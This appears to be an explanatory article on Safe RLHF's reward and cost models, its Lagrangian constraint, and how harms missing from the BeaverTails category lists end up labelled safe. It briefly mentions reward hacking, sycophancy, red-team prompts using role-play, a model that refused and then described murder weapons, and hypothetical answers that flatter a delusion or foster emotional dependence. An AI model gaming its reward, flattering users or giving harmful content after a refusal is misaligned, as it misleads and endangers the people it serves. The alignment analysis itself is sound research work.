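# Harm-category lists in Safe RLHF cost models, and what happens to harms that are not on the list

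## How does Safe RLHF train a model to be helpful under a safety constraint?

Safe reinforcement learning from human feedback (Safe RLHF) trains a language model to answer as helpfully as it can while keeping the average harmfulness of its answers below a set limit. It modifies ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to bring a model's answers closer to what people prefer. Dai, Pan and colleagues at Peking University introduced the method in a 2023 preprint titled *Safe RLHF* and published a revised version under the same title in 2024 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

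In ordinary RLHF, people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learns to give the picked answers higher scores, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model until its own answers score higher. This combines everything people value in an answer into one score, whereas Safe RLHF uses a reward model to score how helpful an answer is and a cost model to score how harmful it is. Training raises the helpfulness score subject to a limit on the harm score. Annotators label each answer safe or unsafe by checking it against a list of 14 harm categories, and the cost model learns from these labels where harm begins. The harms that the safety limit restrains therefore depend on that list and on how far the cost model generalises beyond it.

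### Separate judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness

Dai and colleagues illustrate the need for two scores with a prompt in which a user asks for help becoming a serial killer. Answer A is a refusal that mentions the activity is illegal. Answer B offers help, beginning with the need for careful planning, patience and a strong mental state. An annotator who can give only one verdict has to weigh B's completeness against its danger, and two sensible annotators may weigh them differently.

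Under Safe RLHF, annotators do not have to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness. They rank two answers to a prompt separately on each, and they also label each answer safe or unsafe. For example, answer B might rank as more helpful and answer A as more harmless, with A labeled safe and B unsafe. Because the rankings only compare the two answers, one will rank as more harmful even when both are labeled safe or both unsafe.

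To check whether the separation mattered, Dai and colleagues had crowdworkers annotate the first round's answers again, this time with a single overall preference. Annotators agreed 61.65% of the time on the overall preference, compared with 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they judged the two separately. The researchers also inspected a tenth of the work, and the share they approved fell from at least 90% to below 80% under the single preference. A model trained on the single preference became much more helpful but gained far less in harmlessness than the Safe RLHF model. Separate questions improved agreement only modestly. Annotators still disagreed on roughly a third of comparisons, and that noise carries over into both learned scores.

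### The reward model and the cost model

Both scoring networks rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every answer a hidden score and makes the chance that one answer beats another depend only on the difference between their scores. For a prompt $x$ and answers $y_1$ and $y_2$,

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(R(y_1,x) - R(y_2,x)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

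Equal scores give even odds. A lead of one point gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two points gives 88%. The reward model $R_\phi$ learns its scores by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(R_\phi(y_w,x) - R_\phi(y_l,x)\big)\big],$$

where $y_w$ is the answer the annotator found more helpful and $y_l$ the other one. The loss is small when the model already scores the winner well above the loser. In practice the network is LLaMA-7B, an open language model with seven billion parameters, whose last layer the team replaced with one that outputs a single number. The cost model has the same build.

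Modeling harmfulness takes more than this loss, which depends only on differences between scores. Adding ten points to every answer's score changes no prediction, so the scale has no natural zero. This doesn't matter when the aim is simply to push a score up, but a limit needs a fixed point on the scale. In the slides for their conference talk, *Safe RLHF* (2024), the team says the standard model is inadequate for this reason, since deciding whether a language model is safe takes a threshold. They also tested the standard model. Trained only on the first round's harmlessness rankings, it predicted 69.5% of the rankings correctly but only 55.4% of the safety labels, not much better than chance, and the scores of safe and unsafe answers overlapped.

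The cost model $C_\psi$ therefore learns from two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(C_\psi(y_w,x) - C_\psi(y_l,x)\big)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_w\, C_\psi(y_w,x)\big) + \log \sigma\big(s_l\, C_\psi(y_l,x)\big)\big].$$

Here $y_w$, the "winner", is the *more harmful* answer. The first term is the familiar ranking loss, which trains the cost model to give the more harmful answer the higher cost. The second term uses the safety labels $s$, which are $+1$ for an unsafe answer and $-1$ for a safe one, to push the costs of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it.

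This second term has the form of an ordinary classifier loss, but it is also a Bradley-Terry comparison with a hypothetical answer $y_0$. Suppose that every prompt has an answer $y_0$ exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe, with its cost fixed at 0. An unsafe answer should be more harmful than $y_0$, which the model predicts with probability $\sigma(C_\psi(y,x) - 0)$, and a safe answer should be less harmful, which it predicts with probability $\sigma(0 - C_\psi(y,x))$. Both expressions equal $\sigma(s \cdot C_\psi(y,x))$, the expression in the loss. Nobody has to write $y_0$, because the safety label already gives the result of the comparison.

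Suppose the cost model gives the refusal A to the serial-killer prompt a cost of $-2$ and the advice B a cost of $+3$. The ranking term contributes 0.007 to the loss, B's label 0.049 and A's label 0.127, about 0.18 in all. If B's label changes to safe while the scores and the ranking stay the same, one sign flips in the loss. B's label term then rises from 0.049 to 3.05, and the next training step pulls B's cost down towards the safe side of zero.

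Annotators label a question-answer pair safe only if it poses no risk in any of the 14 harm categories. This label determines whether the pair's cost should be above or below zero. Later steps in the pipeline don't use the category list.

The same group also tried keeping the harm categories in the cost signal. In *BeaverTails*, the dataset paper that supplies Safe RLHF's annotation scheme, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) replaced the cost model with 14 classifiers, one per category, and used either their average or their highest probability as the cost. With GPT-4 as the judge, the resulting models beat the starting model on harmlessness 59.07% of the time with the average and 64.50% with the maximum, compared with 82.57% for the model trained with the single ranking-based cost. Ji and colleagues suspect that the average did worst because an answer flagged in several categories need not be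 more dangerous than an answer flagged in only one.

On held-out data, the first round's cost model predicted the safety label correctly 95.62% of the time and the ranking correctly 74.47% of the time. Label accuracy was 84.54% in the second round and 85.88% in the third. The later data came from models that had already learned to avoid the crudest harmful answers, so the remaining cases were probably harder to tell apart, though Dai and colleagues do not test that explanation.

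### From a limit on every answer to a limit on the average

With both scores in hand, the goal is easy to write down. The language model, $\pi_\theta$, should maximise its expected reward while every answer it could give has a cost of at most zero:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R_\phi(y,x)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad C_\psi(y,x) \le 0 \;\text{ for all } x \text{ and } y.$$

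Reinforcement learning has no simple way to guarantee something about every possible answer, so Dai and colleagues train on a weaker condition, a limit on the average. They define

$$J_R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[R_\phi(y,x)\big], \qquad J_C(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[C_\psi(y,x)\big] + d,$$

and maximise $J_R$ subject to $J_C \le 0$. The constant $d$ is a setting the developers choose. With $d = 0$ the average cost may be as high as zero, and with $d = 3$ it may be no higher than $-3$. The slides describe $d$ as a way "to overshoot the constraint": since some answers will lie above the average, the developers aim for an average well inside the safe region.

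Because Safe RLHF limits the average cost, low-cost answers can offset a very harmful one. Nine answers with a cost of $-5$ and one with a cost of $+15$ average $-3$, which satisfies the strictest limit the team used. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this problem "safety compensation". The average also depends on which prompts the developers train on. In each of the three rounds, between 27% and 30% of the prompts were unrelated to safety, and harmless answers to these prompts presumably lower the average.

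Safe RLHF has a single cost function and a single limit on the average cost, so a model can offset a rise in the cost of its answers about self-harm with a fall in the cost of its answers about theft and still meet the limit. The general theory of safe reinforcement learning allows any number of cost functions, each with its own limit, so a developer could in principle cap different kinds of harm separately.

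The procedure also does not prove that the finished model meets the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) starts from this gap and adds a statistical test meant to give a probabilistic guarantee. Any such guarantee would apply to the learned cost and would not show that this cost tracks actual harm.

### How the weight on cost rises and falls

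To train under the constraint, Dai and colleagues use the Lagrangian method, a standard technique that turns a limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight. The weight is the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, and the problem becomes

$$\min_\theta \, \max_{\lambda \ge 0} \, \big[-J_R(\theta) + \lambda \cdot J_C(\theta)\big].$$

The inner maximisation adjusts $\lambda$, the weight on cost. When the model violates the limit, $J_C$ is positive, so a larger $\lambda$ makes the whole expression larger and the maximisation raises $\lambda$. When the model is inside the limit, $J_C$ is negative and $\lambda$ goes down. The outer minimisation adjusts the language model's parameters $\theta$ to increase reward and reduce cost, with the current $\lambda$ setting the trade-off between them. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for a library of safe reinforcement-learning algorithms,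 describes the change to a standard algorithm as minor: at each policy update the objective becomes reward minus $\lambda$ times cost.

Safe RLHF alternates between the two, updating the language model and then the multiplier. The multiplier's rule is

$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha \cdot \lambda_k \cdot J_C(\theta_k),$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size and a moving average of recent cost scores stands in for the true average. Working with the logarithm keeps $\lambda$ above zero. It also makes the multiplier sluggish when it is small and quick when it is large, because $\lambda_k$ appears in the step itself.

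The third round started with $\lambda = 1$ and used $\alpha = 0.04$ and $d = 3$. Suppose the recent answers have an average cost of $-1$. The cost model probably scores most of them as safe, but $d = 3$ requires an average cost of $-3$ or lower, so $J_C = -1 + 3 = 2$ and the model violates the constraint. The update gives $\ln\lambda = 0 + 0.04 \times 1 \times 2 = 0.08$, which raises $\lambda$ to about 1.083. If the next batch is no better, $\ln\lambda$ grows by $0.04 \times 1.083 \times 2 \approx 0.087$, and $\lambda$ reaches about 1.181. Then suppose the heavier penalty takes effect and the average cost drops to $-4$. This makes $J_C = -1$, and $\lambda$ falls to about 1.127. These small changes add up over hundreds of updates.

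The simpler alternative is to train on $R - \nu C$ with a constant weight $\nu$. Dai and colleagues tried seven values of $\nu$ between 0.01 and 100. The values 5, 10 and 100 over-optimised harmlessness at the expense of helpfulness, and 0.01 and 0.5 did the reverse. The values 1 and 2 came closer, but their models still improved less than the Safe RLHF model. This is decent evidence for an adjustable weight in one setting with one base model. However, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that results depend crucially on the choice of $\lambda$, and that there is limited empirical evidence about updating it automatically, although this is standard practice.

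### The pull towards the reference model

A language model that chases a learned score without restraint tends to drift into odd text that scores well for the wrong reasons. Safe RLHF, like ordinary RLHF, counters this with a penalty for straying from a frozen copy of the model as it stood before reinforcement learning began, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For each token $a_t$ (a word or piece of a word) the penalty is based on

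$$k_t = -\log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid x, a_{1:t-1})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid x, a_{1:t-1})},$$

which is negative when the trained model gives the token a higher probability than the reference model does. Averaged over the trained model's own output, $-k_t$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.

The final version of the method adds $\beta k_t$ to the reward and subtracts $\beta k_t$ from the cost, with $\beta = 0.1$ in all three rounds. The training objective also divides everything by $1 + \lambda$ so that its overall size stays stable. Before the clipping that the learning algorithm applies to its updates, the two steps together come to

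$$\frac{R - \lambda C}{1+\lambda} + \beta \sum_t k_t.$$

The pull towards the reference model is thus equally strong at every value of the multiplier $\lambda$. Only the balance between reward and cost changes, with cost carrying half the weight at $\lambda = 1$ and three quarters at $\lambda = 3$. The 2023 preprint put only half the penalty into each of the two signals, so by the same arithmetic the pull is half as strong at the same $\beta$. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) expresses the whole scheme as maximising expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, subject to an average cost no higher than a threshold $\tau$, which corresponds to $-d$.

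For a kind of answer on which the cost model gives no useful signal, the reward and this pull are the main forces left.

### Three rounds

Dai and colleagues ran the whole pipeline three times, starting with Alpaca-7B, a LLaMA model tuned to follow instructions. They chose it partly because it readily gives both harmful and harmless answers to the same prompt. The three rounds produced Beaver-v1, v2 and v3, and in the second and third rounds annotators judged answers from the previous round's model.

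| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | Alpaca-7B | Beaver-v1 | Beaver-v2 |
| Limit on average cost ($-d$) | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Starting $\lambda$ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Step size $\alpha$ | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Prompts | 5,318 | 4,893 | 5,550 |
| of which from red-teaming | 0 | 464 | 636 |
| Answer pairs | 31,335 | 30,523 | 33,300 |
| of which both answers unsafe | 13,687 | 6,339 | 1,973 |

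The reference model changes every round, so the penalty limits how far each round's model moves from the previous one, but not how far it moves from Alpaca-7B in total.

From the second round on, researchers tried by hand to get harmful answers from the latest model before collecting new data, a practice known as red-teaming, and added the successful prompts to the training set. Some of these prompts asked the model to play a character or to list the advantages of something harmful. Others led the model to refuse but still give a harmful answer. When asked for the ideal murder weapon, for example, Beaver-v1 declined to answer and then described which weapons would suit which killer. Red-teaming changed the mix of prompts, but annotators kept labelling the answers against the same 14 categories.

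By the third round, both answers were unsafe in only about 6% of pairs, down from 44% in the first, and the team reports that training then mostly held harmlessness steady while helpfulness kept rising. Crowdworkers also labeled fewer answers harmful on a separate evaluation set, 2.45% for Beaver-v3 compared with 53.08% for Alpaca-7B.

Dai and colleagues had to choose when to end each round of training, because the formulas do not specify it. They warn that the reward and cost models predict people's judgments correctly only within a certain range, and that training too long against the same pair can lead to reward hacking, in which the language model produces answers that score well without being good. They therefore compared versions of the model from different points in each run and kept one that had learned enough without over-optimising. For this comparison they used human ratings on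 a small test set, along with reward and cost models trained on data from all three rounds.

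## Which harms are on the lists, and which are left out?

The 14 harm categories come from the BeaverTails dataset. Ji and colleagues drew the definitions largely from a red-teaming study by Anthropic, a benchmark of social bias, and a paper on how to test models for harmful text.

The list began as a way to get some 70 annotators to apply the same standard, and it wasn't based on a survey of everything that can go wrong. In the first two weeks of the project, annotators judged the safety of an answer and ranked it against others in a single step, and the research team rejected every batch. The annotators and researchers disagreed about whether a wrong answer counts as harmful and how a model should handle topics such as gun control. Ji and colleagues then split the safety judgment into 14 questions, one per category, and agreement in quality checks rose by about 15%.

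The table gives each category's definition in short form, with examples from the guide that the annotators used.

| Category | Definition | Examples in the annotators' guide |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, offensive language | Hostility over traits such as race or religion; vulgar language | Foul language, but not ordinary slang |
| Discrimination, stereotype, injustice | Unfair treatment or generalisation based on personal traits | Agreeing with a prejudiced remark |
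| Violence, aiding and abetting, incitement | Physical harm or threats; help with violence or illegal activities | Arson, shootings, teaching criminal methods |
| Financial crime, property crime, theft | Illegal acts that cause financial loss; taking property | Fraud, tax evasion, hacking, copyright issues |
| Privacy violation | Unauthorised access to personal data; stalking | Home addresses, contact details, income |
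| Drug abuse, weapons, banned substances | Misuse of drugs; illegal possession or trade of weapons | Marijuana, firearm manufacture, ivory |
| Non-violent unethical behaviour | Morally wrong conduct without violence | Pranks, plagiarism, bullying, nuisance calls |
| Sexually explicit, adult content | Explicit sexual material | Erotic stories, dirty talk |
| Controversial topics, politics | Statements on divisive issues that could cause conflict | Strong opinions about politicians or eating dog meat |
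| Misinformation about ethics, laws and safety | False or misleading claims on these subjects | Wrong advice on how much salt is safe to eat |
| Terrorism, organised crime | Promoting or taking part in either | Human trafficking, organ trading |
| Self-harm | Self-inflicted harm and content that encourages it | Suicide, self-mutilation |
| Animal abuse | Cruelty or neglect | Cruel pleasure in animal suffering, but not pest control |
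| Child abuse | Physical, emotional or sexual abuse; neglect | Abduction, molestation |

Violence is one of the most frequent categories in the data, while Ji and colleagues call child abuse and animal abuse underrepresented. The source of the prompts probably explains much of this imbalance. The team collected over 28,000 questions from two existing sets of hostile prompts, keeping only the first question of each conversation. The questions average fewer than 14 words, and their writers meant to provoke unsafe answers. People trying to do that mostly ask for help with wrongdoing. They have little reason to request a diet plan or a piece of software and then check whether it is sound, so harms to well-meaning users were probably rare in the data whatever the list contained.

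### What later lists added

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) introduces a dataset of 265,000 question-answer pairs with 19 harm categories. *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adapts Safe RLHF to models that take images as well as text. Its dataset, BeaverTails-V, has 20 categories under nine broader headings.

A useful comparison from outside the group is AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the non-profit MLCommons, whose members include companies and universities. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) defines 12 hazards for the benchmark's first full version. The benchmark grades chatbots and does not supply training labels, but its list shows which harms a large and mixed working group agreed to test for.

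| List | Harms named there but not among the 14 | Harms from the 14 with no category of their own |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF (19 categories) | Dangers to public health, environmental damage, psychological harm, mental manipulation, threats to national security, cybercrime, copyright issues | Misinformation, self-harm, child abuse, terrorism, weapons, general unethical conduct |
| BeaverTails-V (20 categories) | General false information, misleading health information, environmental damage, risky stunts, impersonation, horror and gore | Self-harm, drugs, weapons, child abuse, general unethical conduct |
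| AILuminate (12 hazards) | Defamation, nuclear and biological weapons, intellectual property, financial, medical, legal or electoral advice without a disclaimer | General misinformation, controversial politics, general unethical conduct |

Some of the additions only gave separate headings to harms that annotators were already marking. For example, hacking and copyright were included under financial crime, and human trafficking under organised crime. Others filled gaps, such as pollution, which the 14 definitions and the guide's examples don't mention. The old list's violence category includes help with illegal activities, so an annotator could have used it to mark advice on secretly dumping industrial waste as unsafe, but not advice on a legal practice that ruins a river.

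A longer list can miss harms that a shorter one covers. An answer that explains how to cheat in a school exam is unsafe under BeaverTails, whose guide names cheating, and under BeaverTails-V, which has a category for academic fraud. None of the 19 PKU-SafeRLHF definitions clearly covers it, and AILuminate's hazard for non-violent crimes covers only crimes. So the same answer could be safe or unsafe depending on which dataset a developer picked.

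The list also determined most of the questions in PKU-SafeRLHF. Researchers had language models write 77.6% of the prompts, one category at a time, by asking for questions that violated a safety guideline for that category. Few of those prompts are likely to have elicited harms outside the 19 categories.

Researchers still use the older lists. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) converts the 14 BeaverTails categories by hand to fit a newer model's safety template. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) trains on about 30,000 BeaverTails-V examples and tests on about 590 held-out ones from the same 20 categories. It also tests on 13 scenarios from a separate benchmark, which gives some protection against a gap in the first list.

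### Does "non-violent unethical behaviour" cover the rest?

There is a serious case that the original list was nearly complete. Ji and colleagues define non-violent unethical behaviour as anything morally wrong that does not involve violence, including lying, cheating, betraying trust and "any other form of unethical conduct". Since the violence category already includes help with illegal activities, the two definitions together seem to cover everything illegal and everything immoral, which would leave out very little harm. The annotators' guide partly supports this reading, because it files hacking and copyright under financial crime and so does not hold annotators to the literal headings.

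The guide also weakens the argument, because it does not repeat the phrase about any other unethical conduct. Under this heading it lists teaching people to swear, pranks, school bullying, cyberbullying, nuisance calls, plagiarised papers, leaked secrets and artificially raised prices. These are all things that a person does to someone else, usually with the model's help. Annotators who learned the category from these examples would recognise a request for help with a cruel prank, but the examples would not lead them to ask whether a piece of code is secure or whether a comforting answer is good for the person reading it.

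Annotator screening made the guide's examples matter more. Candidates had to match the research team's answers on at least 90% of a test to be hired, and the team continued to spot-check their work afterwards. An annotator who read the category much more broadly than the researchers did would have risked failing the test or the spot checks.

The definition mentions lying, but under the guide, annotators were to judge whether an answer was correct only where this mattered for personal safety, law or morality. The instructions for ranking answers also exclude honesty, with the same exceptions. A false statement outside those cases is therefore acceptable, even if it might be unethical for a person to make it knowingly.

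Ji and colleagues found a notable correlation between the violence category and the catch-all category, non-violent unethical behaviour. They explain it by the breadth of the violence category. Annotators evidently often ticked both for the same answer, and in those cases the catch-all did not change the safety label. This is weak evidence against the catch-all's usefulness, because a correlation does not show how often it was the only category ticked.

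A catch-all category also covers only what its annotators consider unethical. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators had similar cultural backgrounds, and annotators agreed on the safety label 81.68% of the time. The category most likely covered much of the deliberate misconduct that has no category of its own. It is much less suited to harm that nobody in the conversation intends, and PKU-SafeRLHF has no equivalent category.

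### Six hard cases

Under the BeaverTails guide, a **false historical claim** can count as safe if it does not involve safety, law or morality. In the guide's example, a model asked what happened on January 6th answers that Ukraine held a presidential election on that date in 2021, which Volodymyr Zelensky won. Ji and colleagues accept that this is wrong but mark it safe. But the guide treats it as beyond dispute that Hitler was a bad person and that Jews were victims of the Second World War, so an answer denying either would be unsafe. PKU-SafeRLHF has no misinformation category. BeaverTails-V has one, but its definition refers to an intent to mislead, which a model's honest error lacks. AILuminate's defamation hazard covers only living people, and Ghosh and colleagues expressly permit damaging falsehoods about anyone who died at least 25 years ago.

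**Flattery that confirms a delusion** fits the lists poorly. Suppose a man writes that his colleagues read his thoughts through the office lights, and the model praises him for noticing. The BeaverTails guide has a rule against going along with a prejudiced premise, but no such rule for delusions. Under that rule, an answer that simply agrees with an antisemitic remark is unsafe because it contains no rebuttal. If the model also told the man to stop taking his medication, the answer would count as misinformation about safety, but praise alone probably would not. The best match is PKU-SafeRLHF's psychological harm category, which covers actions that lead to emotional distress or mental health issues, but it would apply only if the annotator foresaw that effect. Its mental manipulation category requires deliberate and covert influence for the manipulator's own benefit. Ji, Hong and colleagues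 mention sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, as a known problem of language models, but they don't name it in any of their 19 categories.

No BeaverTails category describes answers that encourage **emotional dependence**. If a model tells a lonely user that it will always be there when her friends let her down, an annotator who reads the exchange once sees only sympathy. The psychological harm category in PKU-SafeRLHF could apply in principle, but annotators would still have difficulty foreseeing the harm. BeaverTails-V mentions emotional isolation, but as a theme of unsettling images.

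**Insecure code** has no clear place on any of the four lists. A shop owner might ask for a login page and receive one that works but lets an attacker type commands into the password field and read the customer database. The BeaverTails guide lists hacking, and the other lists include cybercrime or cyber-attacks, but these entries concern people who attack systems or want help doing so, and the shop owner is doing neither. Saying that the flaw "enables" a later crime, a term in AILuminate's definition, would stretch a rule about helping criminals to cover a programming mistake. The BeaverTails misinformation category is not a good fit either, since the guide limits its safety part to personal safety.

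**Bad medical advice** is on the BeaverTails list because it concerns personal safety. Under the guide, an answer is unsafe if it wrongly tells a user that a certain amount of salt is fine to eat. Annotators have to notice the error to catch it. Ji and colleagues required them to have a college-level education and good English but do not mention medical training, so a plausible but wrong dose could pass as safe. BeaverTails-V lists misleading health information, and PKU-SafeRLHF covers physical injury even when it is unintentional.

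In AILuminate, Ghosh and colleagues tell annotators to check medical, legal, financial and electoral answers only for whether they contain advice and a disclaimer, not for accuracy. An answer that gives a dangerous dose is acceptable if it suggests seeing a doctor, while one that gives a correct dose without that suggestion is a violation. The rule makes sense for annotators who cannot verify medical claims, but it only detects missing disclaimers.

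**Harm that builds up over many turns** is left out for a different reason. Safe RLHF's annotators judge one question with one answer, so no category could reveal a pattern that shows only across fifty exchanges, such as a model slowly persuading someone to distrust their family. Ghosh and colleagues state this limit for AILuminate, which excludes hazards that emerge through extended dialogue and the cumulative effects of repeated interactions. Their rules count a response as unacceptable if it combines available information into a plan of action for a crime, but a model that gave the same pieces in ten separate answers might pass each time.

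### How much of the known range of risks is covered?

Ji and colleagues say that their 14 categories "may not cover all possible types of harm" in question answering, and that they planned to add new ones where necessary. Ji, Hong and colleagues repeat the caveat for their 19 categories. Neither group estimates how much is missing. The BeaverTails safety evaluation could not have provided an estimate, because its 140 prompts covered only the 14 listed categories, with ten prompts for each.

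The closest thing to a measurement of what such lists leave out comes from research on AI risk in general. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collects risks from published frameworks and sorts them into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The March 2026 version holds 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. The average framework covers only 8 of the 24 subdomains, and individual frameworks range from 1 to 20. Only 7% of the frameworks include risks from interactions between AI systems, and 3% include the welfare of AI systems.

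These figures describe general frameworks, most of which were not written for labelling answers, so little about the BeaverTails list follows directly from them. By a rough match of definitions, its 14 categories cover about six subdomains: discrimination, toxic content, privacy, false information, cyberattacks and weapons, and fraud. They could loosely cover a seventh, large-scale disinformation and surveillance. That is close to the average, but the comparison is too harsh on the list, because several subdomains, such as the concentration of power or the decline of job quality, describe effects on a whole society that no annotator could find in a single answer.

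Other subdomains do apply to ordinary conversations and include several of the hard cases. Emotional dependence falls under overreliance and unsafe use, and flattery that reinforces a delusion probably does too. False history falls under false or misleading information, which BeaverTails covers only in part. The closest subdomain for insecure code is security vulnerabilities, although Slattery and colleagues describe it in terms of AI systems and software development tools.

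The catalogue used to measure coverage is still growing. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), the fourth version, released that December, added nine frameworks and about 200 risk categories. An unchanged list that looked complete in 2023 would now cover a smaller share of the catalogue.

A bigger catalogue would not by itself give annotators a better list. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) calls the repository the most comprehensive recent effort, but says it does not show how any one risk is measured. An annotator judging a single answer would need a much narrower question than whether AI weakens human autonomy, along with worked examples like the one about salt.

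## How is a harmful answer labelled when no category fits it?

Under the annotation rules, an answer that does harm in a way the list doesn't cover gets the label "safe". The cost model then trains on it as an example of a safe answer, just as it does on a polite refusal. The rules for ranking answers make this effect stronger. Annotators have some discretion to counter it, but they can rarely do enough to offset the label.

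### Fourteen questions and one label

In the first of Ji and colleagues' two annotation stages, annotators label a question-answer pair unsafe if they answer yes to any of the 14 category questions, and safe otherwise. They judge the question and answer together, because a good answer can remove the risk in a bad question. For example, a pair is safe if the user asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught and the model replies that stealing is illegal and has serious consequences.

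Annotators have no third option, such as "harmful in some other way". A safe label trains the cost model to give the pair a cost below zero, whereas a pair without a label would add nothing to the label term of the cost loss. Annotators also record their certainty on a scale from 0 to 3, but the published loss doesn't use that score, so a hesitant "safe" has the same weight as a confident one.

The guide applies the rule to its 6 January example, in which a model answers with an invented Ukrainian election. Ji and colleagues call the false account "unobjectionable", so the safe label was their decision rather than an annotator's mistake. The harm here is small, and a team trying to stop a model from helping criminals had good reason not to spend effort on it.

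The same rule applies to more serious cases, such as the login page that exposes a shop's customer database. No category clearly covers insecure code, so the pair gets a "no" for all fourteen categories and a safe label.

Ji, Hong and colleagues kept the rule in PKU-SafeRLHF, where a pair is safe only if it poses no risk in any of 19 categories. Their guidelines also define "unsafe" more broadly, as harm to physical, psychological, social, economic, political, emotional "or other aspects". Under that definition, an annotator could mark the login page unsafe. But the label comes from the category questions, so the 19-category rule presumably applies when the two conflict.

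PKU-SafeRLHF also lets annotators withdraw a pair if it contains a factual error or if the question needs expert knowledge of a subject such as coding or finance. An annotator could therefore remove the invented election or the login page from the data, but only if they spot the error or realise that the question is beyond them. The cost model would then have no example of that harm, which is better than having one with the wrong label.

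### Unsafe answers always rank last

In the second stage, annotators rank several answers to the same prompt, each already labelled safe or unsafe. For harmlessness, every safe answer must rank above every unsafe one. The guide calls any other order "a logical error". If the labels are right, this rule makes sense, because the cost model cannot score a safe answer below zero and an unsafe one above zero while also learning that the safe answer is more harmful.

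Suppose the shop owner's request produces two login pages. The first leaks the database. The second is secure but has a vulgar joke in a code comment. Vulgar language falls under the first of the 14 categories and the leak falls under none, so the second page is labelled unsafe and the first is labelled safe. The annotator then has to rank the second page as more harmful than the first, even if they have noticed the leak.

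Dai and colleagues collected three to six answers per prompt and split each ranking into pairs, with each pair carrying the safety labels of both answers. Six answers give 15 pairs, and each answer appears in five of them. A harmful answer mislabelled as safe can therefore enter the loss five times with the wrong label. It is also wrongly ranked as safer than every mildly unsafe answer to the same prompt.

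The helpfulness ranking offers little protection against false answers that the cost model treats as safe. Ji and colleagues tell annotators to ignore correctness as well as safety when they judge helpfulness, and to prefer the more persuasive, specific and credible of two similar answers. The invented election comes with a named winner and a 73% share of the vote, so the reward model could also score a confident false answer like this one highly. In PKU-SafeRLHF, by contrast, accuracy comes first in the helpfulness ranking, so the reward model has a chance to learn to score such answers lower.

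### What the cost model learns from the pair

The cost loss has a ranking term for each pair and a label term for each answer. Suppose the cost model initially gives both login pages a cost of $+1$, which means mildly unsafe. The gradient of the loss shows how strongly each term raises or lowers each cost.

The ranking term depends on the difference between the two costs. Because the costs are equal, the cost model assigns a probability of 0.5 to either page being the more harmful one, and the term pushes the joke's cost up by 0.50 and the leak's down by 0.50. The label term depends on each answer's own cost $C$. An unsafe label pushes the cost up by $1-\sigma(C)$, and a safe label pushes it down by $\sigma(C)$. Since $\sigma(1) = 0.73$, at a cost of 1 an unsafe label pushes the cost up by 0.27 and a safe label pushes it down by 0.73.

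| Answer | Label | Label term | Ranking term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure page with a vulgar joke (listed harm) | Unsafe | +0.27 | +0.50 | +0.77 |
| Page that leaks the database (unlisted harm) | Safe | −0.73 | −0.50 | −1.23 |

The leak gets the stronger push because its starting cost does not match its label, while the joke's does. If the two costs could change independently and moved by exactly these amounts, one step would take the joke to $+1.77$ and the leak to $-0.23$, and a second would take them to about $+2.03$ and $-0.79$. In practice each step is far smaller, and both costs come from one network, so changing one answer's cost also affects the costs of similar answers. From the second round on, Dai and colleagues also added a small penalty that pulls every cost towards zero, but at a cost of $+1$ it contributes only 0.02.

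If the list had a category for insecure code, the annotator would label the leak unsafe and could rank it as worse than the joke. The push on the leak's cost would then be $+0.77$ instead of $-1.23$. The missing category therefore changes the push by 2.00, half through the label and half through the order that the safe label forces. This change is the same for any starting costs, because reversing a label always changes the push by $\sigma(C) + (1-\sigma(C)) = 1$, and reversing a comparison changes it by 1 for the same reason.

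### Where annotators can push back

Annotators are free to rank two answers with the same label as they see fit. If the leaky page is compared with a secure one without a joke, both are labelled safe, but an annotator who notices the leak can rank the leaky page as more harmful. The guide allows this because it describes the safest answer as one that removes the risk in the question without posing additional risks, and it doesn't limit those risks to the 14 categories. When two answers are hard to tell apart, annotators are to use their best judgement.

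Such a ranking changes what the cost model learns. With both costs at $+1$ again, the ranking term pushes the leak's cost up by 0.50 while the label term pushes it down by 0.73, for a total of $-0.23$. Both terms push the secure page's cost down, for a total of $-1.23$. Both costs fall, but the secure page's falls faster, so the leak ends up with the higher cost.

The leak's cost stops falling when the two pushes on it cancel out. Writing $C_u$ for the cost of the unlisted harm and $C_b$ for that of the benign answer, this happens when

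$$\sigma(C_b - C_u) = \sigma(C_u), \qquad \text{so} \qquad C_u = \tfrac{1}{2}\,C_b.$$

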